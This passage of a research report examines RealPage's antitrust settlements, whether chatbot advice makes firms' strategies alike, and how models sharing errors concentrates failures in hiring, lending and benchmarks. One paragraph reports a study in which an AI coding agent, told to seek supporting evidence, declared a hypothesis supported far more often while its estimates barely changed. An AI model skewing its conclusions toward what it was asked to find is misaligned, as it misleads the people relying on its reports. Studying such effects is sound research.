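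All three figures depend on an estimate of the rents landlords would have charged if they had competed, and nobody can observe those rents. The gap between $25 and $70 suggests that the evidence supports the direction of the effect better than its size.

### Similar movements, higher rents and similar landlords

If two landlords who charge $1,500 and $2,000 both raise their rents by 5%, the rents have moved together, but the percentage gap between them is the same. The landlords may also be no more alike than before in how they choose tenants, offer discounts or look after their buildings.

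The evidence that rents moved together is good but indirect. Users' rents responded faster to the same market conditions, so they probably rose and fell more closely together. But Calder-Wang and Kim compared average rents rather than how much users' rents varied. Their results also imply that the software could temporarily widen the differences in rents across a whole market, because users cut rents in the recession while non-users lagged behind.

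The conduct test supports the claim that rents were higher, if its assumptions hold. It provides little evidence about whether rents converged, because landlords can all add the same markup to very different rents.

Evidence that landlords' practices became alike comes mainly from the lawsuit. The Department of Justice alleges that widespread use of the software was likely to align landlords' "pricing processes, strategies, and pricing responses". The department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) on another large manager, Willow Bridge, describes staff reviewing the recommendations every day and using them to set rents. Pinnacle had the same routine. Two firms that price their flats with the same program have become more alike in that respect. To show that the similarity went further, a researcher would also need records of lease lengths, renewal offers, discounts and occupancy targets.

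### The federal settlement

The Department of Justice and RealPage proposed their settlement on 24 November 2025. The department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) gave RealPage 180 days from the court's initial order to make most of the changes.

| Part of the software | What the settlement requires |
|---|---|
| Running | No confidential data from other owners' buildings, with two narrow exceptions |
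| Training | Other owners' data must be at least 12 months old and not from leases still in force |
| Rents in training data | Other owners' confidential rents may train only the model that predicts renewals after an offer |
| Geography | The three existing models may not identify effects more local than a state; other models may identify only national effects |
| Floor and ceiling | Landlords must be able to let recommendations fall below the floor as far as they rise above the ceiling |
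| Daily changes | Any limit must be the same for increases and decreases, and the landlord sets the percentage |
| Automatic acceptance | Each landlord must set its own limits |

One exception lets a building with too little history borrow data from another owner's building, but only from a different metropolitan area and only until it has two years of its own. The other allows RealPage to keep using market surveys from before the end of September 2024. RealPage also must not reward landlords for accepting recommendations, make it harder to reject them, or lower the target number of leases.

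The department accepted state-level effects because states tend to be larger than the local rental markets in the lawsuit. This reasoning fails for at least the District of Columbia, which the settlement counts as a state but which is only the centre of a metropolitan area that extends into Maryland and Virginia.

A monitor chosen by the department will check compliance for three years, at RealPage's expense, and report every year. The department can extend the monitor's term by up to 18 months and can inspect the software's code. The judgment lasts seven years, though the department may end it after four.

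Before the court ruled, the American Antitrust Institute (2026), a nonprofit, submitted a critical commentary, *Closing Costs*. The Department of Justice filed a response to the public comments, and a federal judge in North Carolina approved the settlement in May 2026. The approval appears to have been final, although MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026), dated 18 May, has "preliminary" in its summary. The next day, Dixon (2026), in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, reported that the judge had signed off on the deal. WSOC-TV, a Charlotte station, described a final judgment of nearly 40 pages.

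But the headline is misleading about the states, because the settlement binds only the federal government and RealPage. The North Carolina attorney general's office told WSOC-TV that the state's case was continuing. RealPage has since argued that the federal settlement leaves the states with nothing to sue over. Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reports that a group of states asked the court to reject that argument.

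### Renters' claims and the cases against landlords

Renters also sued RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and managers. A federal court in Tennessee approved settlements of those claims, according to a filing of 15 October 2026 reported in Strupp's (2026) *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. The settlements cover people who rented in buildings licensed to use RealPage's pricing software between October 2018 and November 2025, according to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. The companies that settled deny wrongdoing, and the court did not decide who was right.

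The Justice Department added six landlords to its lawsuit in January 2025. By September 2026 it had reached settlements with Cortland, Greystar, LivCor, Willow Bridge and Pinnacle, according to the trade publication Multifamily Dive. The sixth, Camden Property Trust, had not settled. Pinnacle's agreement, proposed on 4 September, still needed court approval. Some landlords have also paid to settle with states. LivCor, for example, agreed to pay nine states $7 million, according to MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026).

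In some ways, the terms for Willow Bridge and Pinnacle are stricter than RealPage's. They generally bar both companies from using outside software trained on other landlords' confidential data, however old, and from agreeing with a competitor to use a particular pricing product. Each manager must also keep different building owners' data separate, since its clients may compete with one another.

But the Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) for Willow Bridge makes an exception for any product that complies with the RealPage settlement. Willow Bridge and its competitors could therefore go back to RealPage's software. It would no longer use their current leases to advise one another, but they could still get daily recommendations from the same models, trained partly on one another's old leases.

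## Whether advice from language models makes firms alike

RealPage's software needed data from landlords' leases to recommend a rent. A general chatbot can advise a landlord on what to charge, or how many maintenance staff to hire, without drawing on a pool of clients' records. But if thousands of firms ask similar questions and get similar answers, the chatbot may influence them much as a published norm would.

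### How a chatbot can act as a hidden benchmark

A language model writes by predicting which words are likely to come next, based on patterns in its training text. Its answer to a business question therefore tends toward what people usually write on the subject. *When artificial intelligence makes everything similar* argues that generative models are inherently prone to "regression toward the mean", so their output varies less than human work.

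Suppose 60% of what people have written about office attendance favours three days a week, 25% favours two and 15% favours four. A hundred managers who each read one article at random would end up with a mix of views. If they all asked a model that always gave the most likely answer, it would tell all of them three days. Chatbots usually add some randomness, so real answers vary more than this, but their advice can still be nearly unanimous when only a modest majority of the text supports it.

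A manager who asks a chatbot for advice may not realise that the answer is a norm. A salary tool labels its median as a median, but a chatbot's answer looks like advice on one firm's problem and doesn't show how many other firms have received it. The answer also reflects what people write, which may differ from what firms do. A company that replaces its clerks with software may prefer not to publicise it, so the training text could make the practice look rarer than it is.

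The feedback loop works only if firms' responses reach the training text. This happens most directly when the developer trains on its users' conversations, but business contracts often rule that out. A firm may also publish what the model wrote, such as a job advert or an annual report. Even if a firm publishes nothing, journalists can describe its new attendance policy. A confidential memo or a decision not to buy a rival usually doesn't reach the training text at all. Any one firm's text is also a tiny part of the total, and it has no effect until the developer trains another model.

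Computer code shows what such a loop might look like. Programmers often set a "random seed", a number that lets others reproduce a program's random choices. Almost any number will do, but many programmers use 42, a joke from Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) examined code published on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests. When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, about 42% of the entries with a seed used 42. At the earlier rate of growth, the share would have reached about 56% by May 2026, but it reached 91.9%. Those entries are public, so developers could train new models on them. The rise does not prove that developers did so, because models could have learned the habit from older code alone.

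### How uniform the advice is

A study led by Esade Business School in Barcelona tested whether models tailor their business advice to the situation. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Meet 'trendslop,' the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere* that the researchers ran 15,000 simulations with seven models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Each model had to choose between two responses to a workplace dilemma, such as pursuing long-term or short-term growth, or using technology to replace workers or to support them.

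The seven models usually clustered around the same strategy, although their choices should have varied if they were responding to the details of each case. The preference often persisted when the researchers reworded the question or asked for pros and cons. They called the result "trendslop" and traced it to the good or bad associations that words carry in the training text. For example, "augmentation" sounds progressive, while "commoditization" sounds dated. Forcing the models to choose probably exaggerates the uniformity, and ChatGPT sometimes avoided choosing by recommending both options.

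Neely (2026), in *When every AI model gives the same advice*, describes a broader test in which Cody Collier collected 127,918 answers to everyday questions from 65 models made by 30 companies. When asked what to study, the models recommended computer science 90% of the time. When asked where to put $10,000, they chose an index fund in 98% of the answers that named anything. Many financial advisers would also recommend an index fund, so the models may agree on it simply because it is good advice. But there is no correct answer to which book is most likely to change someone's life, and 73% of the answers still named Viktor Frankl's *Man's Search for Meaning*.

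When Collier told the models to avoid the obvious answer, they switched to the same second choice. Their answers changed when they were given specific details about the user's situation or a random number to choose with. The models had no standing instructions and no memory of the user, whereas a company's chatbot may have both, as well as access to the company's files. The test therefore probably shows more uniformity than a firm would see from a chatbot with that information.

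Other tests found much less agreement. Search Engine Land reports that a team compared lists of brands recommended by AI tools and found that the chance of getting the same list twice was under 1 in 100. The New Zealand Marketing Association (2026) describes a field study by a marketing agency, The Optimisers, in which 76 people asked ChatGPT, Google AI Mode and Microsoft Copilot the same three commercial questions. The leading brand often depended on the tool. For KiwiSaver, the national retirement savings scheme, each tool had a different leading brand.

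Lists can differ even when they draw on a narrow set of options. Suppose a tool always picks five brands at random from the same ten. Any two of its lists have a 1 in 252 chance of matching, but they will share two or three brands on average, and no brand outside the ten will ever appear. A low rate of exact matches is therefore compatible with advice that leaves out most of the market. The New Zealand result is stronger evidence of variety because it compares which brand ranked first.

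The tests also used different questions. Models may agree that a firm should think long term but disagree about which accounting package it should buy. Their advice can make firms more alike only if it is more uniform than the advice it replaces. The Esade researchers compare a model to a junior consultant "parroting what's popular". If that is fair, a firm that replaces the consultant with a chatbot may get the same fashionable ideas as before for less money.

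### Why uniform advice can leave firms different

Suppose 60% of firms would put long-term growth first if nobody advised them, and a chatbot recommends long-term growth 95% of the time. Two of its answers picked at random will agree about 90% of the time. Now suppose a quarter of firms follow the chatbot's advice and the rest ignore it. The share of firms that put long-term growth first rises to 69%, and the chance that two firms picked at random make the same choice rises only from 52% to 57%.

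The same advice can make firms less alike if it goes against common practice. If only 10% of firms would have put long-term growth first without the advice, the chatbot raises the share to 31%, and the chance that two firms make the same choice falls from 82% to 57%. A researcher who knows only what the chatbot recommends cannot tell whether it is making firms more or less alike.

Firms can also act on the same advice in different ways. A supermarket and a law firm could both decide to use AI to support their staff, but the supermarket might buy stock-forecasting software and the law firm a tool for searching contracts. Their stated strategies would become more alike without making their daily work any more similar.

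### What people leave to the model

Burtch's Kaggle study separates these levels, using 61,565 entries to 285 contests from 2019 to mid-2026. Kaggle contests are useful for this because everyone in a contest works on the same problem. Burtch compared the entries in each contest on two measures. The first is based on the literal wording of the code, such as variable names. The second uses a model that places programs close together if they do similar things. On test programs that combined five methods with five naming styles, the first measure grouped programs by naming style and the second by method.

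| | Wording of the code | Approach to the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between entries when ChatGPT appeared | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| Change in the monthly trend afterwards | −0.0017 | −0.0007 (not significant) |
| Independent ways in which a contest's entries differed when ChatGPT appeared | 33.5 | 25.2 |
| Change in the monthly trend afterwards | −0.160 | +0.044 (not significant) |
| Change in distance by early 2026 for contestants who had entered before ChatGPT | −0.032 | −0.002 (not significant) |
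| Difference in distance where the AI-written share was 10 points higher | −0.017 | −0.009 |

The wording grew more alike. Newcomers who relied on AI do not explain this, because the work of experienced contestants changed too. Most of the similarity came from routine code, such as code for loading data and drawing charts. Contestants' choices of machine-learning algorithm did not become more alike.

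The evidence that approaches stayed varied is good but incomplete. The estimate for distance is too imprecise to rule out a monthly decline in the variety of approaches larger than the one Burtch measured in wording, but the count of independent differences rules out all but a small decline. However, the last row of the table shows that contests with more AI-written code had slightly more similar approaches, a statistically significant difference.

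Burtch's explanation is that people grow alike in the choices they leave to the model. A contestant who cares about winning picks the algorithm and lets the assistant fill in the rest. By the same reasoning, firms that decide their own strategy but have a chatbot write their job adverts should end up with similar adverts. Firms that ask the chatbot for a strategy leave much more to the model. Kaggle may also understate the risk to firms because its leaderboards reward entries that beat the others and give feedback within minutes. A company may wait years to find out whether its reorganisation worked, and by then may be unable to tell what the alternatives would have achieved.

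People can also hand the whole task to an AI. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had two AI agents, Claude Code and Codex, test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Both agents can plan and run an analysis by themselves, and 73 human teams had already studied the question with the same data. Each agent made 20 separate attempts, with identical instructions and no memory of earlier ones.

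The agents did not settle on one standard method. Codex ran about 18 versions of the analysis per attempt, similar to the human teams' 16, and Claude Code ran about 53. No agent's version exactly matched any human one. But these counts partly measure how many versions each attempt tried, and an agent could try the same 50 versions every time. Some habits were also shared. Codex used ordinary least squares, a basic statistical technique, in 95% of its attempts, and both agents departed from the human teams in the same direction when combining several survey questions into one scale.

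Most estimates from the agents and the human teams showed no clear effect of immigration. But when the researchers told Claude Code to look for results that supported the hypothesis, the share of attempts that concluded it was supported rose from 10% to 90%, although the estimates barely changed. This suggests that the wording of a request may matter as much as the model. Two companies that ask the same agent whether to enter a market could get opposite answers if one of them asks it to look for evidence in favour.

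### What happens inside firms

Italy's ban on ChatGPT in April 2023 made it possible to test the tool's influence on restaurants. *AI as a Centripetal Technology* (Turegeldinova, Amralinova and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which Liu and colleagues found that restaurants' social media posts had become more alike in wording, grammar and meaning when the restaurants had access to ChatGPT. After the ban, similarity fell by 2% to 15%, depending on the measure, and customers engaged with the posts more. The quick reversal suggests that ChatGPT had been spreading a style that the restaurants had not adopted as their own. This is unusually direct evidence about businesses, but it covers only their posts, and restaurants with similar posts can still serve quite different food.

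A study of a weightier decision, how much to invest, had the opposite result. In *Blind imitation or rational decision-making?* (2026), Yongxiang Wang, Zhanhong Wu and Jun Zhang found that Chinese firms that adopted generative AI were less prone to follow their peers' investment decisions. *Generative AI May Reduce Corporate Herd Behavior*, a summary of their work, adds that the effect was stronger in private firms than in state-owned ones, and in high-tech firms than in others.

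Their explanation fits the theory that managers copy rivals when they are uncertain. If a firm cannot judge demand for a new product, its rivals' spending is a useful clue. If a tool helps the firm analyse the market itself, that clue becomes less useful. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, similarly found that language models in laboratory-style trading experiments relied mainly on private information and followed market trends less than people do. However, the models could be guided into herding when herding was profitable.

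Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the Chinese result may have another cause. Better-managed firms may both adopt AI early and think for themselves. Firms could also stop watching their rivals and still end up with the same investment plans because they all consulted the same model. This is more likely once most firms have the tool, so a result from early adopters may not last.

*How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) examines what firms do with ChatGPT Enterprise, the version OpenAI sells to large organisations. The researchers were OpenAI employees and paid contractors, which gave them access to records that outsiders rarely see. One sample covered 17.4 million messages from 1,764 organisations, six months after each adopted the product. Firms differed widely in how fast they took it up, how many staff used it and what they used it for.

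Writing, communication and pulling information together were the most common uses. Early-career staff sent many more messages than senior staff, and marketing and communications staff sent more than executives. By Burtch's reasoning, this pattern makes firms' documents more likely to converge than their strategies. But junior staff also draft the papers that give executives their options, so a chatbot may help determine those options even if no executive uses it.

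Varied use doesn't rule out convergence. One firm may use ChatGPT mainly for contracts and another for advertising, and each may become more like other firms in that area of work. The study did not compare the answers firms received or the decisions they made. Firms that had joined by June 2025 were generating about four times as much text with the product by March 2026, so some of the differences in use may only reflect how far each firm had got in adopting it.

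### What similar products would do to a market

Turegeldinova and colleagues set out what would follow if AI did make firms' products more alike. Their model builds on one that Harold Hotelling published in 1929, in which products lie at different points along a line and customers prefer the one nearest their own taste. Firms first choose how distinctive to be and then set their prices. In the basic version with two similar firms:

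price = cost of making one more unit + t × d

Here d is the gap between the two products, as a share of the line, and t is how much customers mind a poor match. Suppose the unit cost is $20, t is $10 and d is 0.8. The price is then $28. If the firms split 1,000 customers equally, each earns $4,000 above its unit costs. After fixed costs of $2,500, each has a profit of $1,500, before subtracting what it spends on being original.

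In the model, better AI lowers the unit cost and makes products feel more alike, which reduces t. It also makes originality more expensive relative to following the common template, so the firms move closer together and d falls. It raises fixed costs too, because firms need computing power and access to models. Suppose the unit cost falls to $18, t to $8 and d to 0.5, while fixed costs rise to $3,000. The price drops to $22, which benefits customers, but each firm earns only $2,000 above its unit costs and loses $1,000, so the market can no longer support both.

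The firms might adopt AI anyway. Each one gains from cutting its own costs and ignores the damage that similar products do to everyone's margins. In a version with many firms, Turegeldinova and colleagues find that fewer survive as AI improves, yet prices keep falling. Whether prices keep falling depends on how fast fixed costs rise. In the textbook version of that model, prices go back up if fixed costs rise enough, because the remaining firms face less competition.

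The model shows what would follow if AI made products more alike, so it is not evidence that this happens. Its assumption about fixed costs fits a company that builds or customises its own AI better than a café that pays for a chatbot subscription. Cheap tools may even help small firms enter a market. Turegeldinova and colleagues also discuss a model by Zhang, Chen and Guo in which AI-generated content leads human creators to make their work more distinctive, but total variety increases only once the AI itself is creative enough.

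*When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* models firms that let AI choose their strategy. Each firm has its own AI agent, which picks from a large catalogue of business models and learns from the results. The agents eventually become good at predicting the results of the strategies they use, so they stop changing strategy, though better ones may remain untried. Profits can stay high, unlike in the model by Turegeldinova and colleagues. The outcome resembles a stable norm in performative prediction, since it fits the data it produces without being the best available. Firms that have stopped changing could still differ from one another, so this outcome does not imply that they become alike.

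*Beware the Agentic Convergence Trap*, from the business school INSEAD, argues more directly that companies using AI systems with the same market data and similar goals can make identical decisions without coordinating. Its cases, from hospitality, grocery retail and housing, involve pricing and promotion tools that adjust one measurable thing many times a day, so they are weak evidence about a chatbot that someone consults once about a reorganisation. The rental research by Calder-Wang and Kim gives another reason for caution, because landlords who used different programs showed no significant sign of coordination even though they faced the same market.

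### How much of the evidence concerns organisations

Few studies examine organisations themselves. Collier and the Esade team tested models, Burtch studied individual contestants, and Alizadeh and colleagues studied agents working alone. Some studies examine material that businesses publish, but they measure its wording. *Platform Content Convergence?*, for example, compares the text of Airbnb listings before and after ChatGPT appeared. A host can have a chatbot rewrite a listing without changing the price, the cleaning or the cancellation terms. Of the studies of general language models covered here, only the Chinese one measures how closely firms' major decisions follow those of their peers, and it found less imitation. The fear that chatbots are making companies' strategies uniform therefore rests mainly on evidence about the advice chatbots give.

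Firm-level research on AI often addresses questions other than whether firms are becoming more alike. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026) tabulates a range of studies, including work on which firms adopt AI, where its producers are located and what adopters expect to happen to employment. One of the studies, Allen's comparison of three American surveys, also shows a practical difficulty in measuring convergence. It puts AI adoption at about 18%, 41% or 78%, depending on whether the figure refers to firms, workers or the labour force. A firm that reports no use of AI may still get its advice through employees who consult chatbots on their own. In that case, comparing adopters with non-adopters would understate any convergence.

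An experiment could avoid this problem by varying the advice instead of access to it. Researchers could recruit several hundred firms that already use a chatbot and randomly give half of them a version that prompts them for their own costs, customers and constraints before giving advice. They would record pay rules, product ranges and investment in both groups for several years. If generic advice makes firms alike, the firms with the ordinary chatbot should end up differing less from one another, relative to how much they differed at the start, than the firms in the other group.

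## When organisations that share a model share its mistakes

Firms that follow the same model's advice may come to no harm if the advice is good, but if the model is wrong about some cases, they may all get those cases wrong. Suppose ten lenders each wrongly refuse 5% of creditworthy applicants, and a creditworthy person applies to all ten.

| | Lenders err independently | Lenders all follow one model |
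|---|---|---|
| Average number of wrongful refusals | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that no lender errs | 60% | 95% |
| Chance that all ten err | About 1 in 10 trillion | 5% |

Sharing a model leaves the average number of errors unchanged but concentrates them on fewer people. This is bad for a borrower, who needs only one lender to say yes. It can be good where a single error is enough to cause harm. If a fraudster gets past each lender's identity check 5% of the time, ten independent checks give a 40% chance of fooling at least one lender, while a shared check gives 5%.

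Most organisations fall between these extremes, because their models are similar but not identical. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for two models with error rates p₁ and p₂:

chance that both err = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

If two lenders each wrongly refuse 5% of creditworthy applicants, and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both will refuse the same creditworthy person 1.7% of the time, compared with 0.25% if their errors were independent. Halving the correlation would reduce the 1.7% to 1.0%, while halving both error rates instead would reduce it to 0.8%. A lender that switches to a more unusual but less accurate model may therefore increase the number of creditworthy people both lenders refuse.

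### How a more accurate ranking can lead to worse hires

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that a shared algorithm can lower the overall quality of decisions even when it is more accurate than the methods it replaces. In the paper's model, two firms each hire one person. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked applicant still available.

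Suppose two firms are choosing among three applicants, one excellent and two ordinary. Each firm's own recruiters rank the excellent applicant first 60% of the time, second 20% and last 20%. Both firms could instead buy the same, more accurate algorithm, which ranks that applicant first 70% of the time, second 15% and last 15%.

If both firms use the algorithm, they hire the top two people in the same ranking. They miss the excellent applicant whenever the algorithm ranks that person last, which happens 15% of the time. If both rely on their own recruiters, the firm that chooses first misses the excellent applicant 40% of the time. When that happens, the other firm's recruiters independently compare the excellent applicant with the one remaining ordinary applicant. They choose wrongly 30% of the time, so both firms miss the excellent applicant only 12% of the time.

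Each firm nevertheless has a reason to buy the algorithm. The table shows one firm's chance of hiring the excellent applicant.

| | Rival uses the algorithm | Rival uses its own recruiters |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses the algorithm | 42.5% | 50.5% |
| Firm uses its own recruiters | 40.5% | 44.0% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both buy it, and each ends up with a 42.5% chance instead of 44%. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can make everyone's journey slower. The harm doesn't depend on a sudden shock, such as a recession that makes a credit model useless.

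The proof assumes that recruiters at different firms make independent mistakes and that applicants accept whatever offer they get. It also requires that when two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's first choice is still better on average than its second. Finally, the firm that chooses last must do better when its rival has used a less accurate ranking.

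Under these conditions, for any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms would adopt even though it would make them worse off overall. Not every shared algorithm has this effect. In the example, one that ranked the excellent applicant last only 10% of the time would do better than the separate recruiters.

### Cases that every system gets wrong

In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) introduced a measure of outcome homogenization, which occurs when the same person gets a bad result from every decision-maker. They divide the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if errors were independent. If three banks each fail 10% of customers, independent errors would lead all three to fail the same 0.1%. If the actual share is 0.5%, the measure is 5. The ratio can be high even when few people are affected, so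 the actual share matters too.

They then tested whether systems with shared components fail the same people. On three datasets used in algorithmic fairness research, sharing training data reliably increased homogenization, generally more for individuals than for racial groups.

Sharing a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks, had mixed effects. In tests with CLIP, which handles images, and RoBERTa, which handles text, failures overlapped more when the researchers trained only a simple classifier on the unchanged model's output than when they retrained the whole model for each task. Two firms that start from the same model may therefore share fewer mistakes if each adapts it extensively, and a list of which firms use which supplier is a poor guide to shared errors.

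*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) compared three commercial systems on each of three tasks: recognising emotions in faces, recognising spoken commands and judging whether a text is positive or negative. The systems came from companies including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Baidu. On all eleven datasets, the three systems failed together more often than they would have if their errors were independent. The table shows four of the datasets.

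| Dataset | Error rates of the three systems | All three wrong if independent | All three actually wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAFDB (faces) | 28.3%, 34.3%, 38.8% | 3.8% | 15.2% |
| DIGIT (speech) | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| WAIMAI (text) | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 0.3% | 6.5% |
| FLUENT (speech) | 1.9%, 2.5%, 8.1% | 0.004% | 1.0% |

Improving one system did little for the people whom every system failed. When a system improved, only 10% of its newly correct answers were on cases that both of the others got wrong, although such cases made up 27% of the errors it could have fixed. On the WAIMAI dataset, Amazon's system corrected 78 cases that all three had got wrong, but also made 78 new mistakes on cases that the other two were already getting wrong.

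People share mistakes too. Toups and colleagues compared two AI models with two board-certified dermatologists on 656 photographs of skin lesions, using biopsies to establish the right answers. The dermatologists' results were more alike than the models' overall. But on dark skin, the models failed together 8.2 percentage points more often than they would have if their errors were independent, while on light skin they failed together slightly less often than expected. The dermatologists showed no significant difference by skin tone. Replacing doctors with models could therefore reduce shared errors overall while concentrating the rest on particular patients.

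### Four million job applications

The largest field study, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), uses records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that used pymetrics, a company whose software screens applicants through online games. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the job from random people in its database. The models recommended against 41.8% of applications on average, which usually meant rejection without human review.

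Among people who applied for four jobs, the models rejected 10% for all four. If each job had independently rejected the average 41.8%, about 3% would have been rejected for all four. Among those who applied for ten, 4% got no recommendation. Few of these people had been assessed by exactly the same model twice. But pymetrics reuses an applicant's game results for 330 days, so one bad session can count against someone at several employers even if those employers use different models.

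The researchers also had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 models, and every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. But when the researchers limited the simulation to jobs connected to each person's actual applications, people needed to apply for 25 jobs to bring the risk of being rejected for all of them below 0.1%. If the decisions had been independent, 10 applications would have been enough.

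For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. Total rejection was about as common as it would be if the companies had decided independently. The contrast is only suggestive, because the experimenters had made the invented applicants about equally appealing, which left employers with few real differences to agree on. Real applicants differ in ability, so several good models should sometimes reject the same person. The researchers did not test whether the games predict performance at work, so the shared rejections they measured may not be shared mistakes.

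### How often language models make the same mistake

Multiple-choice tests have right answers, so they can show whether models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used two public leaderboards, which rank models by test score. On one with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with one-third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

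Models shared more errors if they came from the same company or had the same architecture. On the larger leaderboard, having the same developer added 6.6 percentage points to the agreement, and having the same architecture added 7.6. These effects are small compared with the overall 42%, so most of the agreement remained even between models from different companies. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for developer and architecture.

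Using extra models may add little when they make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar result as a number of independent votes. The errors of its nine models had an average correlation of 0.391, so the panel had about as much independent information as two models (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18). All nine were wrong on 51 items, 5.1% of the total. If their errors had been independent, they would all have been wrong on fewer than one.

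In tests of 67 leading models, *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that correlations between pairs of models understated how often every model failed on open-ended questions, by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3. One set of hard science questions included some that every model got wrong when it had to write its own answer, but almost none that every model got wrong when it could choose from a list. Organisations usually ask open questions, so multiple-choice tests may make shared failure look rarer than it is in practice.

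A firm might try to avoid sharing other firms' mistakes by using a model from a different family. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 models that judged whether statements were true, reading each judgement from the model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families reduced the average correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another way of reading the judgements it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which tested rough numerical estimates, found that errors were not distinguishably more correlated between models from the same family than between other models. Agents built on different suppliers' models can also share preferences. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari,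 2026) found that agents built on three companies' models had the same favourite carrier on the first day of a simulated freight market.

Better accuracy can outweigh shared errors. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market with real CVs and had people rate how well applicants suited the jobs. Firms made the worst hires when they all used one randomly chosen model. They made the best hires when they used the latest models from several companies, even though those models had more errors in common than a random selection did. The same trade-off appears in Kleinberg and Raghavan's example, where a sufficiently accurate algorithm makes up for the loss of an independent opinion.

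### Why developers may build similar models

Much of the overlap probably comes from training. Developers draw on many of the same public web pages, so their models can learn the same misconceptions. Developers also use similar architectures and similar methods for training on human feedback. Some use distillation, which trains one model on another's answers and can pass on the other model's mistakes. None of these studies separates the effects of data, architecture and distillation across companies.

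Shared benchmarks could also push AI developers in the same direction, much as rankings push law schools. In AI, a benchmark is a test of a model's abilities, not a comparison of organisations' practices. A developer that wants a high score has a reason to adopt the training methods that raised its rivals' scores. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) cites earlier research suggesting that this pressure sometimes leads to institutional isomorphism, in which organisations become more alike.

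Their own data suggest that the pressure is narrower than the theory implies. They recorded 231 tests that 11 developers highlighted when announcing 139 models in 2025. Of these tests, 63.2% were highlighted by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in a single announcement. A few were widely shared, including GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. Developers may therefore be aiming at common targets in mathematics and science and at different ones in other areas.

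However, announcements show which tests companies advertise, and a company may use many others privately. To find out whether shared tests produce shared errors, a researcher could check whether companies that highlight the same tests build models that make the same mistakes on unrelated questions.

### Hard questions or common flaws

Models may fail on the same questions simply because those questions are hard. Suppose half the questions in a test are easy, and two models always get them right. On the other half, each model errs 50% of the time, independently of the other. Each model's overall error rate is 25%, so multiplying the two rates predicts that both will be wrong on 6.25% of questions. They will actually both be wrong on 12.5%, even though neither influences the other and they share no flaw.

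In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) applied this idea to the leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used. They estimated the difficulty of each question and measured only the agreement that difficulty could not explain. Most of the correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, found a similar pattern across 27,842 questions. The median agreement between models, adjusted for chance, was 0.498. After a further adjustment for difficulty, the median correlation was −0.018, which leaves little sign of a general flaw common to all the models, although the two figures measure slightly different things. When ten models answered 1,500 new questions, Zinner found a small remaining correlation of 0.068 between models from different families.

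These adjustments have a weakness, because researchers estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model has the same flaw, the questions that expose it will look hard, and the adjustment will remove the evidence of the flaw. Jo and colleagues demonstrated this with 40 closely related statistical models that predicted people's incomes. When they examined only those 40, the models seemed independent of one another. When they added other kinds of model, the correlation among the original 40 reappeared. They found the same pattern in OpenAI's language models. They also proved that a flexible enough definition of difficulty can explain away any amount of agreement.

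On the larger leaderboard, the models' results clustered more by developer than by skill in particular subjects. Jo and colleagues take this as evidence of some real monoculture. On the smaller leaderboard, they could not tell whether the models were independent or too similar for the test to detect their shared flaws.

What is hard for a machine may also differ from what is hard for a person. Toups and colleagues found that all three commercial systems misread some facial expressions that most or all human labellers agreed on. Difficulty alone would explain their results only if about a quarter of all cases were roughly three and a half times as hard as average. They conclude that difficulty is part of the explanation but makes no difference to the harm. Someone whom every voice system misunderstands, for example, can't use any of them, whatever the cause.

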